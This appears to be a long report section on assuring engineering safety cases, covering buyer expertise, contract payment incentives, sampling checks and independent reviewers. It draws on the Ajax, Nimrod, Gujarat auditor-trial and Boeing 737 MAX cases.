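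On 22 November, around 30 soldiers reported symptoms from noise and vibration during an exercise on Salisbury Plain, and the count later rose to 33. TWZ's *Bad Vibrations* (2025) reports that they had spent 10 to 15 hours in the vehicles. Pollard later said an investigation had found a likely combination of causes, including technical issues and differences in training and experience (Manx Radio, *Ajax armoured vehicle trials will be proceeding cautiously minister says*), so the vehicle may not have been the only cause.

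Markson (2026) reported in *‘Angry is an understatement’* that the ministry removed the programme's senior responsible owner after a review found that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level". Pollard also withdrew the declaration that the force was ready.

Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's projects authority, published a second outside review on 30 November 2026. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) quotes his account of the assurances. The day before the announcement, Pollard asked the senior responsible owner, the commander of the Field Army, the Army's chief and deputy chief, and the National Armaments Director about safety, and received false reassurance.

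Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers. He blamed optimism bias, poor communication, and failures in listening and assurance. Some soldiers who tested Ajax felt the Army had used them as "crash test dummies", according to Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*.

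Simcock found many of the shortcomings that Sheldon had found, although the programme's leadership had changed completely. He reasonably concluded that the causes were cultural and systemic, which means that hiring better people is unlikely to be enough.

Pollard did more than many ministers would have done, but he asked for a conclusion. He might have learned more by asking how long crews had spent in the vehicles without a break, what symptoms they had reported, and who in the Army disagreed that Ajax was safe. A minister doesn't need to be an engineer to ask these questions, though they are easier to think of in hindsight.

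At the end of November 2026, the ministry was keeping Ajax. It had approved another £2.2 billion, mostly for maintenance and support it had always planned, bringing the total above £8 billion. Limited training had resumed. Pollard promised "candour over reassurance", according to LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*. General Dynamics was sending his office a quality report every 30 days, and these reports will be more useful if someone in the ministry has the expertise to challenge them.

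### How much expertise is enough

Manufacturers can object that a buyer will never know as much as the people who designed the product, and that paying for a second set of experts wastes money. They can also argue that the contract already makes them responsible. In its terms of reference for *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, the ministry stated that General Dynamics had to deliver a vehicle that was fit for purpose and met the specification.

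Much of this argument is right, and ONR agrees that a licensee needn't be able to do its contractor's analysis. But a contract mainly settles who pays if the product is bad. The buyer still decides whether to put soldiers in the vehicle, and a fixed price won't protect their hearing if the vehicle is too loud.

It takes less knowledge to find the weak point in an analysis than to produce one. The mapping agency's staff could get a long way with the fuel pipe by asking:

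- Which hazards that could kill someone are still open?
- Which leaks did you leave out of the estimate, and what is the rate if you put them back?
- At what angles of bank did you test the shroud?
- Which control does the rating depend on most, and who has checked that we really carry it out?
- What test result would have changed your conclusion?

Judging the answers takes more expertise than asking the questions. The chief engineer should have a rough idea of what a good answer looks like before hearing it. An engineer who has calculated from the maintenance records that the coupling leaks about once every 50,000 hours will want an explanation for a claim of once every 150,000. Without that calculation, either figure may seem plausible.

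Suppose that one in ten ratings in a long hazard log is wrong, and the agency picks entries at random to examine in depth. Its chance of finding at least one bad rating depends on how many entries it examines and how often its staff recognise a bad rating when they see one:

| Entries examined | Staff recognise every bad rating | Half of them | A quarter of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 22% |
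| 20 | 88% | 64% | 40% |
| 40 | 99% | 87% | 64% |

An engineer who recognises only half of the bad ratings has to check about twice as many entries to do as well as one who recognises them all. One bad rating is often enough to justify sending the whole log back, so a small team can be effective if its members are good. But if only one of 240 ratings is wrong, and that mistake could be fatal, 20 random checks have just a one in twelve chance of including it. So the agency should begin with the hazards that could kill people, especially those whose controls depend on how it uses the aircraft.

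For a few of these entries, the agency will need to hire a specialist for a week, perhaps someone who can calculate how hot the duct gets if a valve sticks. Its permanent staff only need to know that the question matters and understand the answer well enough to act on it, so two or three experienced engineers may be enough for four aircraft of a familiar type.

A new technology is harder to judge, because most of the people who understand it may work for the manufacturer. The agency could start by allowing only gentle turns in cool weather, then allow more demanding flights as its own staff learn from the results. If nobody outside the manufacturer can judge whether even those first flights are safe, the agency isn't ready to accept the safety case.

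## Setting the contract terms and the acceptance checks

A buyer with good engineers can use them when it writes the contract and when it decides whether to accept the finished safety case. According to the Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), a project team influences a system's safety most by setting appropriate safety requirements and having effective contracts with competent contractors. The ministry suggests asking bidders who would be responsible for safety, what experience those people have, and whether the company has faced enforcement action. If the answers show that a bidder isn't competent, the team should reject the bid.

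This guidance doesn't cover how to price the work, and even a competent contractor can have good financial reasons to write a poor safety case.

### What a fixed price rewards

Suppose the mapping agency pays a consultant £400,000 to analyse 100 hazards on its survey aircraft. A full analysis costs the consultant £3,000 per hazard, while leaving a hazard open with a note recommending further work costs £1,000. If the consultant analyses all 100, it spends £300,000 and makes a profit of £100,000. If it leaves 40 open, it spends £220,000 and its profit rises to £180,000.

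The consultant can earn the extra £80,000 without lying, because all 40 notes may be accurate. It also has a reason to leave open the hazards that most need investigating. The £3,000 is an average, and the hazards that cost the most to close are the ones that need a test rig or a week in the hangar, often because nobody knows the answer yet.

The agency could withhold £4,000, one hazard's share of the price, for each hazard still open at delivery. Leaving 40 open would cost the consultant £160,000 in fees and cut its profit to £20,000. Any deduction above £2,000 per hazard would make finishing the work more profitable.

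But the agency now pays for each entry marked "closed", and the consultant can mark an entry closed without doing the analysis. A false closure also costs the consultant about £1,000 and earns the full £4,000, so 40 of them bring the profit back up to £180,000. To deter this, the agency has to check some entries and charge a penalty for each false closure it finds. If it checks 20% of entries at random and always recognises a false closure, a £10,000 penalty costs the consultant an average of £2,000 per false closure, which equals the saving from skipping the analysis. The penalty therefore has to exceed £10,000, or £20,000 if the agency's staff recognise only half of the false closures they check.

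This assumes that the consultant could have finished the analysis. If the tilting rig isn't free until after the delivery date, the consultant can either honestly leave the entry open and lose £1,000, or falsely close it and make £3,000 before any penalty. The difference is £4,000, so even with perfect checkers the penalty has to exceed £20,000 to deter a false closure. The agency withholds money for unfinished work, which makes it more expensive for the consultant to admit that work is unfinished.

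It can reduce this problem by paying £1,500 for an open entry that explains what is missing, what it would take to finish, and how much harm the hazard could do in the meantime. The consultant makes £500 on such an entry, less than the £1,000 it makes by finishing, so it still has a reason to finish when it can. When it can't, a penalty of just over £12,500 is enough to deter false closure.

Large penalties can be hard to collect, since English courts won't enforce one that is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest. The agency could instead require the consultant to pay for someone else to recheck the entire log if a random check finds even one false closure. With five false closures among 100 entries, a random check of 20 has a 68% chance of finding at least one. With only one false closure, the chance is 20%, so this clause works best against a consultant who falsely closes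 entries often.

### Paying by time or in stages

Under time-based pay, the agency might cover the consultant's costs and add a third, so that a full analysis of all 100 hazards still costs £400,000. Under staged pay, it might pay £100,000 for the hazard list, £200,000 for the analyses, and the last £100,000 only when it accepts the case. The consultant's profit under each arrangement would be:

| Terms | All 100 hazards analysed | 40 left open | 40 falsely closed, and nobody notices |
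|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | £100,000 | £180,000 | £180,000 |
| Fixed price, less £4,000 per open hazard | £100,000 | £20,000 | £180,000 |
| Cost plus a third | £100,000 | £73,000 | £73,000 |
| Staged, with £100,000 due on acceptance | £100,000 | £80,000 if the agency refuses the case; £180,000 if it accepts | £180,000 |

Time-based pay removes the reward for skipping work, as long as the consultant records its hours honestly, but it rewards unnecessary work. If the consultant spends £4,000 on each hazard instead of £3,000, its profit rises to £133,000 and the agency's bill to £533,000. The agency therefore needs someone who can decide when a minor hazard, such as the sharp edge of the locker door, has had enough analysis.

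Staged pay works only if the agency is willing to refuse an unfinished case. If the consultant leaves 40 hazards open and the agency refuses the case, the consultant earns £20,000 less than it would have by finishing. But if it thinks the chance of acceptance is more than one in five, it earns more on average by leaving the hazards open. An agency that has already announced the date of its first survey flight may well seem that likely to accept.

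None of these terms suits the whole job. The agency could pay by time, up to a limit, for finding hazards and for analyses whose cost nobody can estimate in advance. It could pay fixed prices for routine analyses and hold back a final payment until acceptance. It should agree the hazard list before it fixes any price for the analysis. If the consultant receives £400,000 regardless of the list's length, it saves £3,000 for each hazard it leaves out. That is more than it saves by falsely closing a hazard, and an omitted hazard leaves no entry for the agency to check. A price per hazard would instead tempt the consultant to split one hazard into three, so the chief engineer should approve the list.

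Payment terms mainly affect an author's deliberate choices, such as how many hazards to analyse and whether to admit that some analyses are unfinished. The valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues suggested that such terms may have little effect on an author who sincerely believes that a leak is unlikely.

### Clauses to settle before work starts

The Ministry of Defence says a contract should specify the safety requirements, define the interface between the contractor's safety work and the ministry's, and state who can accept a risk. The contractor should supply its safety data in a form that others can audit, and give the ministry's safety authorities access to audit it. These requirements are sensible, but a buyer also needs terms on money and time. For the survey aircraft, six clauses would cover most of what is needed.

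The contract should require the consultant to assess the aircraft over its whole life and as the agency flies it, with old seals and steep turns. ASEMS says the safety case should address the system's whole life even if the contractor works on only part of it. It also says the contractor shouldn't write the case in isolation, so the buyer has duties as well. If the contract gives the consultant two days with the mechanics and the agency can't spare the mechanics until April, the delivery date should move back.

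**Access to evidence.** The agency should be able to see every test run, including the failures, along with the leak records and the calculations behind each rating. Under the same guidance, the contractor answers to the ministry for its subcontractors' work, but that doesn't necessarily let the buyer see a test laboratory's files. So the consultant should have to put the same access clause in its subcontracts.

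**Disclosure of unfinished work.** *Nimrod Information*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes a QinetiQ report about a maintenance contract for the Nimrod. The Nimrod Support Group had mapped recurring fuel leaks from one major overhaul to the next, but its contract did not require it to tell the project team the full extent of the problem. Neither the team nor BAE Systems appeared to know the details. A forum post is a weak source, but this gap is easy to leave in a contract because each party may assume that the other would mention anything important. The agency's contract should require the consultant to state on the first page of every report how many hazards are open, which could kill someone, what work remains, and which tests failed or never took place. With this term, the consultant could no longer mislead the agency just by leaving these things out, although it could still lie.

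The agency's safety manager should hold the money for safety analysis, and only the chief executive should be able to move it. If one manager pays for both the aircraft and its safety analysis, an overspend on the aircraft is likely to come out of the money for analysis. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave lists the financial pressures on the ministry, including a 3% budget cut over 2000 to 2003 and an assumed efficiency saving of 3% a year from 2000 to 2004, which overlapped with work on the Nimrod safety case. Under ASEMS, a project should warn senior managers if it lacks the resources to make a robust argument, but the money may already be gone by then.

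**The contract should not pay the safety team a bonus for meeting deadlines.** Clive Sheldon's review of the Army's Ajax vehicle found that the 2020 target led people to concentrate on near-term milestones at the expense of later ones. Civil Service World reports that Sheldon thought this had compromised safety. This is only indirect evidence about bonuses, because the pressure came from a target, but a bonus would give people a personal reason to respond in the same way.

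Removing deadlines altogether would also be a mistake, since an analysis that arrives after the fleet is built is of little use to the designer. The ministry asks bidders whether all safety deliverables will be linked to project milestones. The agency can set a date for an honest report on the state of the work, and pay the same whether the report's conclusion is "ready" or "not ready".

**The right to reopen.** ASEMS says people should keep trying to refute a safety case throughout the system's life. If new evidence undermines an argument they had accepted, they should question the whole case and, if necessary, take the system out of service. The contract has to state who pays for reopening the case. It would be fair for the consultant to pay if it made a mistake or withheld a result, and for the agency to pay if it moves the aircraft to the desert. The agency might also hold back £40,000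 for two years, because a right to have work redone is worth little if the firm has closed.

### Relations with industry after the Nimrod

Haddon-Cave devoted chapter 25 to relations with industry. According to the executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints, the chapter recommends "a new Industry Strategy" to address flaws that the Nimrod safety case revealed in the "bilateral and triangular relationships" between the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ.

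The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists the ministry's relationship with industry as one of three subjects in the Defence Secretary's response that December. He told the Commons that a review of contract conditions was under way, according to Irwin Mitchell's *New air safety body to be launched*. Replying to a freedom of information request, the Ministry of Defence (2016) listed the four recommendations it had rejected. None of them concerned industry, so it presumably accepted the ones in chapter 25 at least in principle. These statements show what the ministry intended, but not whether later contracts rewarded different behaviour.

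A buyer that hires both an author and an adviser for a safety case usually has a separate contract with each, and neither contract necessarily gives the adviser a right to see the author's work. The buyer should therefore write the adviser's access into the author's contract, and use the adviser's contract to require the adviser to read the author's reports before signing anything.

### Accepting the case

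When the safety case arrives, the agency's staff should take six steps before the chief executive decides whether to accept it:

1. Count the hazards by status and by how much harm each could do.
2. Pick entries at random and examine them.
3. Compare the log with a hazard list that someone else made.
4. Trace the worst hazards back to the original evidence.
5. Ask the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.
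6. Record who disagrees, and why.

Counting the closed, open and unclassified hazards takes an hour at most, and it would have exposed the state of the Nimrod's hazard log. If a log has 62 closed hazards, 30 open and 8 unclassified, the agency can compare those numbers with the summary on the consultant's first page. It should then ask how many of the 38 hazards not yet closed could kill someone. A case with three open hazards may be in worse shape than one with 30 if the three are fire hazards.

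The agency should choose the random entries itself, after delivery. If the consultant knows in advance which 20 entries the agency will check, it only has to do those 20 properly. Staff should also agree beforehand what counts as a defect, such as a rating that the evidence doesn't support or a control that nobody has fitted. Otherwise, people who want their aircraft may excuse every defect they find.

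For the third step, two mechanics and a pilot could spend a day listing hazards before they see the consultant's log. If they list 40, and 32 of these are among the consultant's 100, the consultant has found 80% of the hazards they listed. If the consultant also found 80% of all the hazards on the aircraft, there are about 125 in total and the consultant missed about 25. The mechanics and the pilot found eight of those, which leaves about 17 on neither list. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

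The estimate is probably too low. It assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely to be on the other, but obvious hazards tend to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither. The estimate is still a useful warning. The Ministry of Defence wants a preliminary safety analysis before it invites bids, and a buyer that does this already has a second list.

Staff should trace every hazard that could kill everyone on board, not just a sample. For the fuel pipe, the chief engineer would start with the claim that the risk is acceptable, find the test that supports it, and read the rig's own record for the angle and the number of runs. Someone should then go to the hangar to check whether the shroud is on the aircraft and when the mechanics last changed the seal.

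A project's safety committee can make a decision with the designer and the safety case report's author present, but nobody who operates or maintains the system. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* (2024) lists users and maintenance specialists among those who should sit on the committee, as appropriate, but the basic quorum consists of the person with delegated responsibility for safety, the project safety manager, the design organisation, a customer representative and the report's author. The project can add to the quorum, and the mapping agency should add a pilot and a mechanic.

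The same procedure requires minutes to record challenges to the safety argument and the committee's response. The ministry made this change after Ajax. If the committee doesn't recommend authorising a document, it should record its reasons. Under ASEMS, a project that rejects specialist advice must also justify this with evidence. If advisers keep raising the same safety point and the project keeps discounting it, a more senior person must endorse the decision.

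These are good rules, but they don't ensure that the decision-maker hears about the dissent. They were all in force by July 2024, yet the minister still received false reassurance about Ajax in November 2025. The page the agency's chief executive signs should include the objections, in the objectors' own words.

The chief executive can then accept the case, refuse it, or accept it with limits on how crews use the aircraft. ASEMS tells the decision-maker to consider how people will learn of any limits, who will enforce them, and whether they create new hazards or interact badly. For example, the agency might ban steep turns until someone has tested the shroud at an angle, and tell crews to keep the hot duct switched off. Each limit makes sense alone, but a crew that flies into icy cloud under both would have no de-icing and could turn back only slowly.

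### How many entries to examine

A very small sample will usually expose a hazard log in bad condition. If 40% of the entries are open, someone who reads five at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one open hazard, because the chance that all five are closed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Rarer defects need a larger sample. If 5% of entries are defective, the chance of picking *n* entries without finding a defect is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. The numbers needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one defect in a long log are:

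| Share of entries that are defective | Staff recognise every defect | Staff recognise half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 14 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

A short log needs fewer checks because each entry is a larger part of the whole. If five of the agency's 100 hazard entries are wrong, 45 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The 20 checks used to set the penalty for false closure may be enough to make cheating unprofitable, but if five entries are wrong through honest mistakes, the agency has about a one in three chance of missing them all.

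A log can still contain defects after a sample of 59 entries comes back clean. If 5% or more of the entries were defective, a clean sample would occur less than one time in 20. But in a log of 1,000 hazards, a 4% defect rate would still leave 40 defective entries, and the sample doesn't measure how serious they are.

### Hazards that nobody listed

The status counts, evidence traces and random samples all rely on the entries in the log, so they miss any hazard that nobody listed. The withheld payments and penalties don't apply to such a hazard either. The second hazard list is the best of these checks, but it will have the same gaps as the first if both teams worked from the same drawings or have only flown the same type of aircraft. It helps to include someone from another operator, and to read accident reports from similar aircraft before making the list.

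The checks can also miss a slanted case. If the consultant excluded four of six leaks for reasons that sound sensible, the entry still has a test, a calculation and a reference, and a hurried checker will pass it. Checking entries one at a time won't reveal two hazards that are dangerous only together, because each entry may be sound on its own.

Some of these faults won't be found until the aircraft is in service. The Ministry of Defence expects the safety committee to keep looking for evidence that the system is less safe in practice than the case predicted. If a mechanic finds fuel in a part of the wing that the log doesn't mention, the log needs at least a new entry. The agency should also use its right to reopen the case to find out why the log missed that part of the wing, and whether it missed anything else for the same reason.

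## Appointing a reviewer who is independent of the author

The mapping agency can hire an independent reviewer to look for faults in the safety case that the agency's own acceptance checks miss. To be independent, the reviewer must have had no part in writing the case and must be able to reject it without serious harm to their own interests.

### Six ways to depend on a client

A reviewer can be free of the manufacturer in five of the following ways and still depend on it in the sixth.

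| Question | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The manufacturer picks a firm it has used before | The agency or a regulator picks from a list that the manufacturer doesn't control |
| Who pays? | The manufacturer, once it has the report | The agency, from money it set aside before the work began |
| Who controls access? | The manufacturer sends the documents it considers relevant | The reviewer can ask for any record and talk to any mechanic |
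| Who can end the appointment? | The manufacturer, at a month's notice | The agency's chief executive, who must give written reasons |
| Who sees the report first? | The manufacturer, which comments on a private draft | The manufacturer and the agency, on the same day |
| What other work does the reviewer want? | The manufacturer's next three contracts | None from the manufacturer for an agreed period |

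Other work that the reviewer's firm does for the manufacturer is easy to overlook, and it can be worth far more than the review. Suppose the review pays £40,000 and the other work brings in £600,000 a year. If a harsh report creates a 10% chance of losing that work for a year, the firm's expected loss is £60,000, which is more than the fee. That loss is the same even if the agency pays for the review.

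Showing the manufacturer a draft is useful because the reviewer may have misread a drawing. The agency can allow this if it receives the draft at the same time and has the reviewer list every later change, with the reason for it. The agency also has to guard against conflicts of interest among its own staff, so a programme manager who has announced the date of the first survey flight shouldn't choose the reviewer either.

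### Grades of independence in the standards

Engineering standards mostly grade independence by how far the reviewer is from the author in an organisation. Some require more distance for more critical systems. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, and its counterpart for cars, ISO 26262, uses levels from A to D, with 4 and D the most demanding.

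| Standard | Grades of independence | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Independent person, department or organisation | SIL 1: a person. SIL 2: a person or department. SIL 3: a department or organisation. SIL 4: an organisation |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | I0: a review is advisable, by someone other than the author. I1: the same, but compulsory. I2: the reviewer also has a different direct superior. I3: the reviewer is independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product | For the overall safety assessment, I0 at level B, I2 at level C and I3 at level D |
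| EN 50129 (2018), for railway signalling | An assessor outside the project team | The assessor may still work for the supplier if the safety authority agrees |
| Def Stan 00-056, for British defence contracts | A safety auditor from an independent organisation | Where the project appoints one; there is no graded scale |

Where IEC 61508 allows two grades of independence, the stricter one suits a new or complex design, or a team that hasn't built anything similar. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's table, which sets only the minimum independence required. ABB, an engineering company, notes that IEC 61511, the related standard for process industries, is more relaxed and doesn't tie independence to the SIL or to the consequences of failure. A chemical company should therefore decide which standard it is following before it picks an assessor.

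These grades deal well with people's difficulty in finding mistakes in their own work. They do much less about financial conflicts of interest, because the reviewer's salary can still come from the company that needs to sell the product. Omron (2025) quotes a note in IEC 61508 under which a firm's own safety unit can count as an "independent organisation" if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers.

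A reviewer from outside the company may still depend on it for work. Testing firms such as Intertek (2026) offer independent assessment for SIL 3 and above, but a developer can choose among them and decide whom to hire next time. An in-house reviewer with a secure post and a pension may find it easier to reject a safety case than a small firm that gets 40% of its income from one client. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, but it signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports.

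### A trial of independent auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company selects and pays the auditor comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to file a yearly audit with its pollution control board. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports the readings. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

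The scheme already had safeguards that many safety managers would recognise. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and at many plants the measurements alone should have cost more, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

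Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of the plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
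2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

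Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with a second measurement in both groups. The first two rows of the table cover particulates, an air pollutant.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings that fell just inside the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
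| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still reported far more readings just inside the particulate limit than the colleges found.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms, and it indicates that the dishonesty came largely from the terms of the job.

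Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extreme readings account for part of the effect, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. This pattern fits how the board imposed penalties. The board seldom closed plants slightly over a limit, but it issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

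Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but other things could have changed that year. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an unmonitored auditor could have kept the extra money. They also warn that two years may be too short to see back-checkers start to collude with auditors.

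Gujarat's board approved the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. India's national audit rules of 2025 adopt part of it. According to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*, they assign auditors at random and bar them from projects in which they have a financial stake or whose owners they have served before. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. If plants can still bargain over the fee, random assignment may do much less good than it did in the trial.

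### What a safety case reviewer could borrow

The agency could copy, almost unchanged, the arrangement in which the company that funds a review does not choose the reviewer. The manufacturer would pay a set sum into a fund, and the agency or a regulator would choose the reviewer and pay them from it. Reviewing firms could then no longer win work by being known as lenient.

The agency could also copy the practice of paying an adequate fee. If a proper review takes 40 days at £1,000 a day, a firm that bids £15,000 probably doesn't plan to read everything. Competitive tendering tends to favour that firm, so the agency should estimate the effort first and ask firms to compete on quality.

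Back-checks are harder to copy because a second reading of a chimney nearly settles how much dust is in the smoke, but two honest engineers can disagree about whether a shroud makes a fuel leak "remote". The agency could still have a second reviewer examine a fifth of the hazards without seeing the first reviewer's findings. A disagreement would be a reason to ask both for their reasoning, but it would be unfair to treat the disagreement as proof that either had been careless or dishonest.

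The agency can't pay reviewers for accuracy, because nobody knows the right answer, but it could test their diligence with planted errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal like this, in which an employer changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. The agency might put ten mistakes into the reviewer's copy of the case, such as a leak rate with a misplaced decimal point or a reference to the wrong test. A reviewer who finds only four has probably missed real mistakes too. The agency has to keep a clean copy so that no planted error reaches the hangar. This method tests whether someone has read the case carefully, but it is a poor test of their judgement on open questions.

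Random assignment needs a fairly large pool of reviewers. The Gujarat trial had more willing auditors than it could use. Suppose, though, that only ten people in the country can judge the survey aircraft's fire analysis. Four work for the manufacturer and three have recently advised it. Choosing at random among the other three is still worthwhile, but each may hope for a job with the manufacturer one day. The pool may be just as small for a new type of reactor or an advanced AI model.

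The agency can widen the pool by hiring from abroad or by splitting the review by subject, since a specialist in hot ducts doesn't need to know about survey flying. If the only expert on some point has worked for the manufacturer, the agency can question that person as a witness and let someone else sign the review. Rotating reviewers frequently would waste scarce knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning the client's business is expensive, as it surely is with a complex aircraft.

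A review also has to go to someone who will act on it. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the board was known to punish them. If the agency intends to accept its aircraft whatever the reviewer finds, better terms for the reviewer will make the report more accurate without making the aircraft safer.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The United States relies much more on the manufacturer, letting the manufacturer's employees carry out part of the regulator's review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an airliner meets the safety rules. Forecast International explains that a manufacturer with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) can do some of this certification work under FAA supervision.

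Boeing has held such an authorisation since 2009. More than 1,000 people in its ODA unit do this work, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered. These "unit members" inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them. A unit member may have to tell colleagues that their design doesn't comply. Boeing, which wants to sell the design, may then review that member's pay.

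The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface much further.

Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because they assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one failed sensor could trigger MCAS. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA.

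The FAA delegated approval of the MCAS safety assessment to Boeing's unit, and many of the FAA's own specialists didn't learn how much more powerful the software had become. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. A Boeing pilot was later prosecuted over the gap in the FAA's knowledge and acquitted.

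In its chapter on production pressure, the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. Of the unit members who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The answers show that a large minority of the FAA's delegates felt pressure from the company while they worked for the public, though they don't show that anyone pressured the people who assessed MCAS.

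In its September 2020 report, the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, which is a reason to look for support from other sources. The FAA itself had sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020. Claims Journal (2020), citing the Transportation Department's inspector general, reports that the letters were about possible undue pressure on unit members.

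The committee also criticised the FAA's managers for deciding in Boeing's favour after the agency's own inspectors had recommended otherwise, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Even a fully independent reviewer can have no effect if a senior official sides with the client.

### Changes since the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now has to approve each unit member whom a manufacturer selects, and can penalise a company that interferes with their work. For certain critical design features, the FAA can't delegate the decision until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, which were the weak point in the MCAS assessment.

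The expert panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. A unit member's company supervisor also took part in the yearly audit of that person's work for the FAA. Some engineers had hardly met their new supervisors and were still reporting to the old ones.

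FAA staff told the panel that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either group. This account is useful corroboration of a similar finding by the House committee four years earlier, because the panel included people from NASA and the FAA itself.

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Pressure on the factory floor had continued. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that in a Boeing survey that May, only 47% of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their team kept up its standards despite the schedule. The survey covered employees in general, not just factory workers, and some of the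 other 53% may have given a neutral answer.

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft to fly. The FAA had taken this task back after the crashes and later production faults, and under the new arrangement Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Comparing Boeing's weeks with the FAA's could show whether Boeing's inspectors pass aircraft that the FAA's would stop.

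### The case for delegation

Regulators delegate because they don't have enough staff or know enough about each design. Boeing's unit alone has over 1,000 members. If replacing them cost a hypothetical $200,000 per person per year, the FAA would need $200 million a year, which a government could afford. Finding replacements would be harder because most of the people who understand Boeing's flight controls work for Boeing. Those the FAA hired away would know less about each new model as the years passed. The panel found that both Boeing's unit and the FAA office overseeing it were already losing experienced staff.

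Defenders can also point out that delegation is normal in aircraft manufacturing, and that flying became very safe while regulators relied on it. Delegation is therefore compatible with safety, though the safety record can't show how many accidents it caused or prevented. FAA engineers might still have missed the fault in MCAS, since Boeing had not given them the simulator result.

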